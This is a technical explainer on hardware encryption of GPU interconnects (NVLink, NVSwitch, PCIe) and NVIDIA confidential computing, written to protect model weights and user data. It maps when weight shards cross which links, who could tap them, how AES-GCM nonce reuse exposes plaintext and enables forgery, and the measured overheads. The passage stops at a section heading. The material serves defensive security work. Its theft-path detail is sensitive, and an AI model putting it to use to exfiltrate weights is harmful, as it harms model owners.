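# Encrypting NVLink, NVSwitch and PCIe Links Between AI Accelerators

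## The links a weight shard crosses, and who could listen

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who copies the weights and knows how they fit together has the model. According to *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 GB at two bytes per weight, and training it takes four to ten times that much memory. An NVIDIA B200, a GPU (graphics processor, now the usual kind of chip for AI), has 180 GB of memory. Operators therefore split large models across several GPUs, and the part of the weights that one GPU holds is called a weight shard.

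GPUs that share a model must constantly exchange data. PCIe, an industry standard, connects a GPU to the server's main processor (the CPU) and to devices such as network cards, which carry data to other machines. NVLink, NVIDIA's own much faster link, connects GPUs to each other, usually through NVSwitch chips that forward the traffic. This data travels over circuit boards, connectors and cables, where somebody with the right access could read it. To prevent this, the sender can encrypt data before sending it, generally with the cipher mode AES-GCM, and the receiver then decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it. NVIDIA first offered this for GPU traffic on some links in its Hopper generation (H100, H200), and extended it in Blackwell (B200, B300) and Rubin.

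### When the weights themselves travel

Weights first cross these links when an operator starts a model. They come off storage, usually pass through the server's main memory, and go over PCIe to the GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil, a company that serves models from protected hardware, mention loads of a terabyte in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They measured 55.7 GB/s for an ordinary unencrypted copy from main memory into a B300. At that speed a terabyte takes 18 seconds over one link, or a little over two seconds if eight GPUs each fetch a different eighth and the storage keeps up. Loading is a convenient time for a thief to listen because the whole model crosses PCIe. If the operator is only running the model (inference), the weights then mostly stay in GPU memory, so a thief who misses the load has to wait for the next restart.

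Training moves weights far more often. In fully sharded training each GPU stores only a slice of every layer, yet needs the whole layer in order to compute with it. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes a cycle that repeats for each group of layers:

1. The GPUs perform an all-gather, in which each one sends out its slice and ends up with all the slices.
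2. They run the forward pass (the model's prediction) and delete the slices that belong to other GPUs.
3. For the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, they gather the same weights again and delete them again afterwards.
4. A reduce-scatter adds up the resulting gradients, the suggested changes, and leaves each GPU with the sums for its own slice, which it then updates.

In an all-gather across N GPUs, each GPU receives (N − 1)/N × S, where S is the total size of the weights (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*). A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. If it is split across eight GPUs, each GPU stores 17.5 GB and receives the other 122.5 GB on every forward pass and again on every backward pass. Each GPU also sends out its own 17.5 GB, so someone who taps both directions of a single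 GPU's links gets the entire model within one pass.

Engineers try to cut this traffic to increase speed. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few of them for each piece of input. In 22 of the model's 51 expert layers, the GPUs keep the gathered expert weights in memory, so they gather them only once per update. The sending GPU also rounds the weights to an 8-bit format before sending them, which halves the volume. These measures do little to prevent theft. The receiving GPUs multiply with the 8-bit copies directly, so a recording of them would contain working weights, though less precise than the 32-bit originals.

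Even when every GPU keeps a full copy of the model, new weights usually cross the links because the GPUs divide the optimizer's work. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into new weights, and its records take a lot of memory. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* describes how to divide those records among d GPUs, which in a common number format reduces memory from 18 bytes per weight to 6 + 12/d. Each GPU then updates only its share of the weights and sends the results to the others through an all-gather. NVIDIA's *Parallelism Strategies Guide* recommends this method for all multi-GPU training. PyTorch has an optimizer that does the same, except that each process broadcasts its updated weights.

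Finally, a training run saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state that let it restart after a failure. In NeMo, NVIDIA's training framework, each process writes its own shard to shared storage and reads it back when loading the checkpoint. If the operator has changed how the model is split since the save, processes also read shards written by others. A full checkpoint is more useful to a thief than the weights alone, because the optimizer state would let him continue the training.

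### What activations and gradients give away

Much of the other traffic is activations (the intermediate values a model computes from its input) and gradients. The way the operator divides the work determines which of them a link carries. The sizes below come from Avesani and colleagues' worked example, a small model with 128 million weights and 12 layers on eight GPUs, with batches of 32 text sequences of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) each.

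- Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and different training text. The GPUs sum their gradients in an all-reduce, which leaves the total with all of them, once per update. The payload is as big as the model, here 256 MB.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. Activations go forward to the next GPU and their gradients come back, about 50 MB each way per batch.
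- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside every layer. The GPUs all-reduce activations twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass, which comes to about 2.4 GB per batch over the 12 layers.
- Context parallelism cuts a long input into chunks, and the GPUs pass intermediate results of the attention calculation around a ring.
- Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token's activations to the right expert and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 such exchanges per forward pass for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, two for each of 58 layers.

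One exception is *HybridEP* (2025), which proposes a form of expert parallelism for slow connections between data centers in which some GPUs fetch the expert's weights instead of sending their tokens to it. Large training runs also combine several forms of parallelism. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, NVIDIA recommends 1,024 GPUs with eight-way tensor, eight-way pipeline and two-way context parallelism, which leaves eight data-parallel copies. Tensor parallelism requires so much communication that engineers normally keep it inside one machine, as Amer and colleagues note. The gradients and any weights that the data-parallel copies exchange are then more likely to leave the machine through its network cards.

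In plain data parallelism, every GPU calculates the new weights from the old ones and the summed gradients. Someone who recorded every sum, and had the starting weights and the optimizer's settings, could repeat the calculation and get very nearly the same model. Without the starting weights, the recording contains only changes to the weights. That is a serious obstacle if training began from random numbers, but hardly any obstacle if a company is fine-tuning a public model.

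Activations reveal the weights less directly. A listener on a pipeline link sees the inputs and outputs of a group of layers, and would have to search for weights that reproduce that mapping. The listener has more to work with than an ordinary customer, who sees only the final output, but would probably end up with an imitation rather than a copy. Activations also carry users' text in processed form, which is a good reason to encrypt them even if protecting the weights is not a concern.

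### An eight-GPU server and a 72-GPU rack

HGX is NVIDIA's baseboard for eight GPUs, which server makers build into their own machines. NVIDIA's *Components*, part of a reference design for B300 servers, lists the connections. NVLink and NVSwitch join the eight GPUs on the baseboard. Eight PCIe links connect the baseboard to the host, the part of the server with the CPUs and main memory. Eight ConnectX-8 network cards on the baseboard, one per GPU, carry traffic to and from other GPU servers, while a separate BlueField-3 card handles storage and external networks. PCIe traffic is easier to access than NVLink traffic because it leaves the baseboard, while NVLink traffic stays on it.

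The NVL72's NVLink network fills a rack. *Hardware*, in NVIDIA's DGX GB200 documentation, lists 18 compute trays, each with two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs, and nine switch trays. In *Case Study*, a Hot Chips talk, Norton (2025) gave their order in the rack as ten compute trays, then the switch trays, then the other eight compute trays. Each tray slides onto connectors at the back of the rack, and behind these runs a "spine" of passive copper cables. DCD's *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs* reports that the spine has 5,000 cables totaling two miles.

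A tap on one switch chip would see roughly one-eighteenth of each GPU's traffic if the load is even. The rack's nine switch trays hold two chips each, and each of the 18 chips has 72 ports, one for every GPU, for a total of 1,296. A single cable carries much less. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* gives 200 Gb/s per lane. Dividing the rack's total NVLink bandwidth by that rate gives 5,184 lanes, close enough to DCD's cable count to suggest that each cable carries one lane in one direction. If so, a tap on one cable would pick up 25 GB/s, or 1/36 of what a GPU sends.

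Inside a compute tray, each Grace CPU connects to its two GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link that carries the bulk transfers an HGX server sends over PCIe. Network cards and disks still use PCIe. Traffic to other racks travels over optical fiber. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, which covers the newer GB300 version, lists 144 fiber cables per rack just between the ConnectX-8 cards and the network switches. The Vera Rubin NVL72, the next rack in the series, also has 72 GPUs but doubles the NVLink speed. According to IntuitionLabs, NVIDIA said in August 2026 that the rack was in full production.

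Published link speeds are easy to misread. NVIDIA, in its description of the Vera Rubin platform, gives NVLink, NVLink-C2C and PCIe in bytes per second with both directions added together. Network cards come in bits per second, and the figure covers one direction. In gigabytes per second:

| Link | What it connects | One direction | Both directions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5, 16 lanes | HGX B300 baseboard to host, per link | 64 | 128 |
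| PCIe Gen6, 16 lanes | Blackwell or Rubin GPU to host or devices | 128 | 256 |
| NVLink-C2C, Grace Blackwell | CPU to GPU | 450 | 900 |
| NVLink-C2C, Vera Rubin | CPU to GPU | 900 | 1,800 |
| NVLink 5 | Blackwell GPU to other GPUs | 900 | 1,800 |
| NVLink 6 | Rubin GPU to other GPUs | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| ConnectX-7 (400 Gb/s) | GB200 tray to network, per card | 50 | 100 |
| ConnectX-8 (800 Gb/s) | B300 or GB300 to network, per GPU | 100 | 200 |
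| ConnectX-9 (1,600 Gb/s) | Vera Rubin to network, per GPU | 200 | 400 |

In each direction, NVLink 5 carries nine times as much data per second as a ConnectX-8 card and fourteen times as much as a Gen5 PCIe link. To avoid slowing NVLink 6, encryption has to process 1,800 GB/s each way per GPU. The speed also makes recording harder for a listener, though less than it might seem, because he needs to record only one pass over the weights.

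### Who could listen

Listening is easiest for a malicious host, meaning the machine's operator or an intruder who has taken over its operating system or its hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. In an unprotected server, either one can read main memory as loads and checkpoints pass through it, and can order the GPU to copy out its own memory, without any tools. Verma and Drean explain that confidential computing, the approach behind NVIDIA's protections, assumes that an adversary with access to the host can read and write any data outside the processor chips.

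A technician can listen without touching the software. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that PCIe bus analyzers are common in the industry. Chip makers use them for debugging and compliance tests. The analyzer sits between the host and the GPU, records everything on the copper lines and turns it into readable form. NVLink is proprietary, so an equivalent is presumably harder to buy, but someone with enough money could build one.

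An implanted component does the same job permanently. It could be an interposer, a small board or chip that somebody inserts into a PCIe or memory connection at the factory, in transit or during a repair. Once installed, it needs nobody in the room, and it might change data as well as read it. A related worry is the baseboard management controller, a secondary computer with its own network connection that lets staff administer a server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that it could be catastrophic if the wrong people gained access to it. When a Hopper or Blackwell GPU is in CC mode, the setting that turns on its protections, it blocks the controller's paths to customers' data and leaves only basic information about the GPU's health.

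An attacker who compromises a switch doesn't need a tap, because the traffic already passes through the switch. According to NVIDIA, each NVSwitch tray in an NVL72 has an operating system, a management controller and the software that controls the NVLink network. An attacker who took over one tray would control two of the 18 switch chips and, by the estimate above, might see a ninth of every GPU's traffic.

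NVIDIA's white paper lists software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe, among the threats that CC mode is meant to stop. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. A state intelligence agency could plausibly mount a sophisticated physical attack.

### Protected environments and their edges

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced area of a machine whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a processor has to work on plaintext, and until TEEs arrived the operator could read that plaintext in memory. A GPU in confidential computing (CC) mode still keeps data unencrypted in its cores and attached memory, inside the package, so arithmetic runs at nearly full speed and the slowdown occurs where data enters or leaves.

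For AI work on NVIDIA hardware, the CPU side of the TEE is a confidential virtual machine (CVM). An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer, typically rented by a cloud customer, and the hypervisor beneath it can read all its memory. With Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts that memory and keeps the hypervisor out. The operator assigns whole GPUs to the CVM, up to eight on Hopper and Blackwell. The operator can still cut the power or the network connection, but should not be able to read the CVM's contents. By default, the GPU cannot access the CVM's private memory either, so the CPU and GPU need a protected way to pass data to each other.

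Before handing over any secret, a customer also has to check that the machine is genuine. The customer does this through attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed report of the device, firmware and settings that are running. Trust in the report rests on a key in the GPU's fuses and a boot process that runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. As Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, the driver in the CVM first agrees on session keys with the GPU's firmware, then attestation takes place, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds. A model's owner could store the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine whose report passes the check.

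The trust boundary is the set of components allowed to see plaintext. Encrypting a link removes its wires from that set. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVLink traffic is in plaintext, so the owner of the weights has to trust the baseboard and its four NVSwitch chips as well as the GPUs. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink, so a tap on the board's wiring yields only ciphertext. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA describes a single TEE that spans the rack. That boundary includes 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and in fully sharded training any one of those GPUs could leak the whole model if its firmware were compromised.

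## Authenticated encryption at link speed

AES-GCM uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM). AES encrypts a 16-byte block under a secret key, which is 256 bits long on NVIDIA's links. GCM applies AES to longer messages. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), written for NIST, the US standards agency, defines GCM and is still the standard in force.

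### How AES-GCM protects a packet

Besides the shared key, every message needs an initialization vector, a number that must never occur twice under the same key. It normally has 96 bits and can travel in the open. The sender then takes four steps:

1. It appends a 32-bit counter to the vector, which gives a 128-bit block, the size that AES accepts. It reserves the block with counter value 1 for step 4.
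2. It counts on to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and encrypts each of these counter blocks with AES. The output is a keystream, which looks random to anyone without the key.
3. It combines the keystream with the data by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is the ciphertext, which is exactly as long as the data.
4. It computes an authentication tag of up to 16 bytes. Starting from zero, it XORs in one ciphertext block, multiplies the result by a secret number H, XORs in the next block, multiplies again, and finishes with a block that holds the message's length. It then XORs the total with the AES encryption of the reserved block. H, the hash subkey, is what AES produces from a block of zeros.

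The receiver generates the same keystream and XORs it with the ciphertext to restore the data. It also recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received. The tag can also cover a plaintext header, so a switch can read the address and the receiver can detect any change to it.

With this kind of encryption, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data. Without the tag, an attacker who knew where a weight's sign bit was could therefore reverse the sign without the key. Because of the tag, the attacker also has to guess a tag that matches the altered data. By Dworkin's formula, the best known forgery succeeds with a probability of about n/2^t, where n is the number of blocks that go into the tag and t is the tag's length in bits. For a 256-byte packet and a 128-bit tag, that is about 17 in 2^128.

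### What a repeated vector gives away

If a sender uses the same key and initialization vector for two messages, it encrypts both with the same keystream. A listener who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream and gets the XOR of the two plaintexts, so a listener who knows one plaintext can recover the other. For example, if one message is a buffer of zeros and the other is part of a weight shard, the XOR equals the weights in that part.

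Repeating a vector also lets an attacker forge tags. Each tag is the total from step 4 XORed with an encrypted block that depends only on the key and the vector. XORing the two tags removes that block and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. For 256-byte packets without a header, the equation has at most 17 solutions, few enough to try them all. Dworkin, who calls the rule against repeats "almost as important as the secrecy of the key", explains that an attacker who knows H can replace the contents of a recorded packet and compute a valid tag. H doesn't reveal the AES key, so packets with unrepeated vectors stay confidential, but the receiver can no longer trust what arrives.

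The simplest way to avoid repeating a vector is to use a counter. Dworkin suggests splitting the 96 bits into a 32-bit fixed field, which identifies the sender, and a 64-bit counter, which goes up by one with every message. Two devices that share one key for both directions need different fixed fields, or their first messages would use the same vector. A power cut is also dangerous if the counter restarts at zero under the old key, because it then repeats earlier vectors. NVIDIA's design should avoid this. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys disappear whenever a GPU resets or the virtual machine ends, so a restarted counter would be used with a new key.

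Counting also defeats replay, in which an attacker records a valid packet and resends it later. In the scheme that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, both ends keep a counter, and the receiver decrypts with its own value instead of one supplied by the sender. If an attacker resends packet 42 when the receiver expects packet 57, the receiver computes the tag with vector 57, finds a mismatch and reports an error. The same check detects deleted or reordered packets. Because the two counters must stay synchronized, the link has to repair ordinary transmission errors before decryption begins.

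### How much hardware 900 GB/s takes

NVLink 5 carries 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction, or about 56 billion AES blocks a second. AES with a 256-bit key puts each block through 14 rounds of scrambling. A hardware engine can give each round its own stage, so that one block enters and another leaves on every clock cycle. At 2 GHz, such an engine handles 32 GB/s, so a GPU would need about 28 of them to encrypt what it sends and another 28 to decrypt what it receives. Rubin's NVLink 6 would double both numbers. These counts are only illustrative, because NVIDIA has not published its design. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell's NVLink has hardware that encrypts and decrypts at "(near) line speeds".

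GCM suits this kind of hardware because its engines can run in parallel. Each counter block can be encrypted independently. The tag calculation can also be divided. Although each multiplication uses the previous result when the tag is computed serially, the calculation expands into a sum in which each ciphertext block is multiplied by its own power of the hash key H, so several multipliers can each compute part of the sum. Separate packets can also go to separate engines.

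Software on a CPU could not encrypt NVLink traffic at link speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that one core of an Intel Xeon 6767P reached at most 13.9 GB/s with AES-256-GCM, even with the processor's special AES instructions. Encrypting one GPU's outgoing NVLink traffic would take about 65 such cores, and a server with eight GPUs would need about 520. A PCIe Gen5 link, at 64 GB/s, would need only five, so software encryption is realistic for PCIe, and NVIDIA uses it there on the CPU's side. *PipeLLM* (2024) describes how the GPU's copy engine, a hardware unit that moves data in and out of GPU memory, decrypts the data on the other side.

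### How long a key lasts

A key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data, and at these speeds it can reach that limit quickly. The times below assume that one key protects everything a GPU sends over NVLink 5, in packets carrying 256 bytes of data each, or 3.5 billion packets a second. NVIDIA hasn't published its packet format for encrypted NVLink or how it divides the traffic among keys, so the real times could be longer.

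| Limit on one key | Amount | Time at 900 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, NIST's maximum | 2^32 packets | 1.2 seconds |
| Attacker's advantage below 2^-32 | about 2^48.5 blocks | 2 hours |
| Total data, Dworkin's suggested cap | 2^64 blocks | 10 years |
| 64-bit counter | 2^64 packets | 166 years |
| Every possible 96-bit vector | 2^96 packets | 710 billion years |

The limit for random vectors is so low because two can match by chance well before all possible values are used. Among 2^32 random 96-bit numbers, the probability that any two match is about 2^-33, just below the 2^-32 that Dworkin allows. The limit is a problem outside AI too. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called it significant because busy applications have to change keys so often. In *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, Preuß Mattsson calculated that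 random vectors leave GCM with less than 128 bits of security. Vectors built from a counter avoid chance repeats, and Dworkin exempts them from the 2^32 limit if they are 96 bits long.

Nertney and Mandakolathur give a far larger figure, writing that vectors run out after 2^96 − 1 uses and that the key must then be replaced. This is correct as a count of the possible vectors, and Dworkin doesn't forbid a counter that fills all 96 bits, but it is a badly misleading guide to how long a key can be used. Dworkin's suggested layout gives each sender 2^64 vectors, about four billion times fewer. The key would reach his cap on total data even sooner, since every packet contains at least one block.

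NVIDIA's warnings also fit poorly with the larger figure. In its H100 release notes, NVIDIA (2024) wrote that each virtual copy engine has a 96-bit vector that follows a fixed sequence, and that transfers fail once the vectors run out. If all 96 bits were a counter, no customer would ever see that error. The counter may be much shorter, or NVIDIA may have listed the error only for completeness.

The two-hour limit in the table comes from a subtler weakness. Under one key, AES never turns two different counter blocks into the same output, whereas random blocks would occasionally repeat. After σ blocks, this lets an attacker tell the keystream from random data with an advantage over guessing of up to about σ²/2^129. This bound reaches 2^-32 after two hours of full NVLink traffic and one half at Dworkin's cap of 2^64 blocks. The weakness is much less serious than a repeated vector, because ruling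 out a few possible values for unseen data tells the attacker almost nothing about a weight shard. Cautious designers still replace keys well before the cap.

NVIDIA's management software uses the same measure. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* express the threshold for replacing a key as a maximum "attacker advantage", not as a number of vectors. When NVIDIA formally released the H100's CC mode in February 2024, customers had to restart the CVM to get new keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that the software replaces keys automatically, but in release notes from the same month NVIDIA (2025) listed the feature as unsupported in Blackwell's single-GPU mode and Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Hopper's single-GPU mode was therefore the only mode in that release with automatic key replacement. A customer who plans a training run of several months should check whether the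 exact driver version supports the feature in the mode they will use.

NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) proposes a longer-lasting replacement, wGCM, which would use 32-byte blocks and 192-bit initialization vectors and could safely accept 2^64 random vectors per key. The proposal would also end support for tags shorter than 96 bits in ordinary GCM. NIST had not yet written a draft standard when it published the call, and chips already in service would keep using the modes their circuits support.

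### Lost bandwidth and added delay

Even if the engines keep up with the link, encryption uses some of the link's capacity, because the ciphertext is as long as the data and the tag is extra. A 16-byte tag on every 256-byte packet adds 6.25%. Sending a 12-byte initialization vector as well would bring that to about 11%, which is another reason to have both ends keep count instead. PCIe allows one tag to cover several packets, and a tag that covers eight adds less than 1%. Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink bandwidth losses of roughly 10 to 18% on Blackwell. That is more than a 16-byte tag on every 256-byte packet would cause, so either the packets are smaller or something else reduces bandwidth too.

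Encryption also adds delay, which faster links don't remove. The AES stages take 14 cycles, or 7 nanoseconds at 2 GHz. The sender can hide this delay because it knows the next counter values and can prepare the keystream before the data arrives. The receiver has to wait for the tag before it can trust the data. One NVLink 5 connection to a switch chip runs at 50 GB/s, so a 256-byte packet takes about 5 nanoseconds to arrive and a group of eight takes about 40. Asad and Grunseid measured a much larger delay. With encryption on, short writes between GPUs took about four times as long, an increase of about 11 microseconds. Most of that increase must come from something other than the cipher's arithmetic.

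In their PCIe measurements, a 4 KB transfer between the CPU and a B200 in CC mode ran at 0.13 GB/s and a 64 KB transfer at 1.86 GB/s, or about 31 and 35 microseconds. The larger transfer took only slightly longer, despite carrying 16 times as much data, because most of the time was fixed overhead, including 3 to 6 microseconds to set up the cipher. At 64 MB the rate reached 9.64 GB/s, limited by the work per byte. A program that sends many small messages is therefore slowed by the fixed overhead even when it uses a tiny fraction of the bandwidth.

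### Who decrypts along the way

Most NVLink traffic passes through a switch, and the designer has to decide whether the switch gets a key. In hop-by-hop encryption, each link has its own key, and the switch decrypts every packet and encrypts it again for the next link. In end-to-end encryption, only the two GPUs have the key, and the switch forwards ciphertext. An attacker who taps a cable can't read the traffic under either scheme. An attacker who takes over a switch can read it under hop-by-hop encryption but not under end-to-end.

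End-to-end encryption also saves hardware in the switch. An NVSwitch chip in an NVL72 rack has 72 ports at 50 GB/s each, so hop-by-hop encryption would take about 113 of the imaginary 32 GB/s engines to decrypt incoming traffic and as many again to encrypt outgoing traffic. But end-to-end encryption needs more keys, and there would be 2,556 if every pair of GPUs in the rack had its own. It also leaves addresses readable, because the switch needs them to forward packets, so a listener can see which GPUs exchange data and how much. The same choice exists for PCIe switches, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a switch between CPU and GPU should let encrypted traffic flow through.

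A switch without keys cannot perform in-switch reduction, in which NVSwitch chips add values from several GPUs to save traffic in an all-reduce. Adding AES-GCM ciphertexts does not produce an encryption of the sum, and the tag would no longer match. Multicast, where the switch copies one packet to many GPUs, is possible in principle, but all the receivers would need the same key and would have to expect the same initialization vector, which is awkward when each pair of GPUs keeps its own counters.

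CC mode blocks NVSwitch multicast on Blackwell, as Asad and Grunseid report, but this doesn't show that NVIDIA encrypts NVLink end to end. NVIDIA also lists multicast as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where NVLink traffic is in plaintext, so the restriction must sometimes have another cause.

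## Bounce buffers and software encryption between CPU and GPU

On Hopper and Blackwell servers, weights normally reach the GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the CVM, the GPU and the hypervisor can all read. The CVM puts only ciphertext there. The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory directly because it lacks the key and the processor blocks its access. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP let devices access only the pages that the CVM has marked as shared. This protects the CVM from malicious devices, but by default it also blocks genuine GPUs. TDISP, covered in a later section, can lift the restriction for a GPU that the CVM has checked.

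### The path of one block of weights

Suppose the CVM has 64 MB of a weight shard in its private memory. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (2025), describe how such a block gets to an H100, and later work adds some details:

1. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the CVM, reads the block. The memory controller decrypts it on the way to the CPU core. Yang and Jog, in *LÆGIS* (2026), put the added delay at only about 40 clock cycles, because dedicated circuits do the work.
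2. The core encrypts the data again in software, this time with AES-GCM and a key that the driver shares with the GPU.
3. The core copies the ciphertext and its tag into the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU's copy engine fetches them over PCIe by direct memory access (DMA), which means that it reads host memory without the CPU's help.
5. The copy engine decrypts the data, checks the tag and stores the plaintext in a protected region of GPU memory.

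Results return the same way, except that the copy engine encrypts and the CPU decrypts. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls while about 8.4 GiB came back from the GPU. That is an average of 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If loading uses the same size, the 64 MB block crosses in about 125 pieces.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to observe a running H100. They found eight logical copy engines with four keys each, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system. Several channels (queues of work for the GPU) can share an engine's keys, but each channel has its own counter for initialization vectors. NVIDIA presumably includes a channel identifier in each vector to avoid repeats.

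The two groups that measured Blackwell in 2026 disagree about which memory serves as the bounce buffer. Verma and Drean name SWIOTLB, a pool of shared pages that Linux keeps for devices that can't reach a program's memory. Asad and Grunseid traced that pool and saw activity only for disk and network traffic, while the GPU used separate buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages. Asad and Grunseid's evidence is stronger, since Verma and Drean mention SWIOTLB only as an example and in a diagram. Both groups ran driver version 595.71.05, so a software update is unlikely to explain the difference. If Asad and Grunseid are right, giving Linux a larger SWIOTLB pool won't speed up copies to the GPU. It might still help when loading weights from a virtual disk, because they pass through that pool on their way into the CVM.

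### Commands take an encrypted path too

The CPU also sends commands to the GPU. Most of them launch kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Normally the CPU writes commands to a queue in host memory, and the GPU reads them from there. If CC mode left that queue unprotected, a malicious host could change the commands, perhaps to make the GPU copy weights out.

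Gu and colleagues traced how the driver for unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically, protects its commands. The driver encrypts the commands and puts them in shared memory. A copy engine then decrypts them into the GPU's protected region, and the GPU runs them only from there. Ordinary programs launch kernels through a closed-source part of NVIDIA's software, and Gu and colleagues could only infer that it works similarly.

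They also found that messages between the driver and the GPU's system processor, a small control processor, have encrypted contents but plaintext headers. A malicious host can see when the driver makes a call, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop calls by changing the queue's pointers.

### Measured speeds

Yang and colleagues (ISPASS 2025) provide a useful baseline for Hopper. They compared an Intel TDX virtual machine with an ordinary one on a server with H100 NVL GPUs and Xeon Gold 6530 processors fixed at 2.1 GHz. In CC mode, copies of up to 1 GB peaked at 3.03 GB/s. One CPU core could encrypt 3.36 GB/s with AES-GCM, so encryption was the main bottleneck. Across a set of benchmark programs, copies took 5.8 times as long on average as without CC mode, and kernel launches took 1.42 times as long. Kernels ran only 0.48% longer when their data was already on the GPU.

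Asad and Grunseid tested B200s in a server with Xeon 6767P processors. They used the same machine and disks for each pair of runs and changed only the GPU's CC setting and the TDX protection. Large copies ran at about 10 GB/s per GPU. Sending data to the GPU with four threads was no faster than with one, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. The driver handles each GPU's encrypted session on a single core, so only adding GPUs, each with its own core, can raise total throughput. Asad and Grunseid timed kernel launches with a small program that used no AI framework. Verma and Drean ran similar tests on B300s, also with TDX.

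| Test | GPU | Source | CC off | CC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large copy to GPU | B200 | Asad and Grunseid | not given | about 10 GB/s |
| Copy to GPU, method not given | B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Copy from pinned memory | B300 | Verma and Drean | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Copy from pageable memory | B300 | Verma and Drean | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |
| Kernel launch | B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
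| Kernel launch | B300 | Verma and Drean | 7.4 µs | 26 µs |
| Kernel launch and wait for result | B300 | Verma and Drean | 14 µs | 55 µs |

Much of Blackwell's apparent speed advantage over Hopper here, about threefold, probably comes from the CPU and its software. Yang and Jog repeated the encryption test on the same model of Xeon as in the H100 study, with two versions of OpenSSL, the encryption library that the driver uses for ordinary copies. Version 3.0.2 reached 3.03 GB/s and version 3.4.1 reached 8.61 GB/s, and copies to the GPU sped up by a similar factor. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) recommends version 3.5.0 or newer because it uses the CPU's AVX-512 instructions.

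Programmers use pinned memory to make copies faster. The operating system won't move it, so the GPU can normally fetch from it directly. In CC mode the GPU can't reach it, and the driver apparently substitutes managed memory, which it moves between CPU and GPU page by page. According to NVIDIA, memory requested as pinned shows up as managed in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and Yang and colleagues saw the same label in a profiler. On their H100, pinned and ordinary (pageable) memory were about equally fast in CC mode. On the B300, pinned memory was slower, and Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA hasn't optimized it for CC mode.

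This may also explain the 3.5 GB/s in the table, which Asad and Grunseid mention in a passage about NVLink and don't reconcile with their 10 GB/s. The unencrypted copy in the same comparison reached 51.6 GB/s, which almost certainly required pinned memory, since pageable memory reached only 19.2 GB/s on the B300. If the encrypted copy also used pinned memory, 3.5 GB/s is only slightly below the range that Verma and Drean found. An old version of OpenSSL could also have caused the low figure. Either way, 10 GB/s seems the better estimate for a well-configured B200, and the 15 GB/s from pageable memory on the B300 suggests that some systems can do better.

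It is less clear why kernel launches slow down so much. Yang and colleagues profiled a launch on the H100 and blamed calls to the hypervisor, including those that turn private pages into shared ones. Asad and Grunseid blame the encrypted channel to the GPU's system processor. That fits poorly with Gu and colleagues' report that this processor communicates only with the driver in the operating system's kernel, while ordinary programs launch GPU kernels by another route. Verma and Drean found that most of the added time went into setup before encryption, and they leave it to NVIDIA to identify the cause. None of the three groups thinks the cipher itself is the main cause of the slowdown. Both 2026 groups found that the overhead roughly doubles when a B200 or B300 runs in multi-GPU mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch in that mode.

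### Loading once and offloading repeatedly

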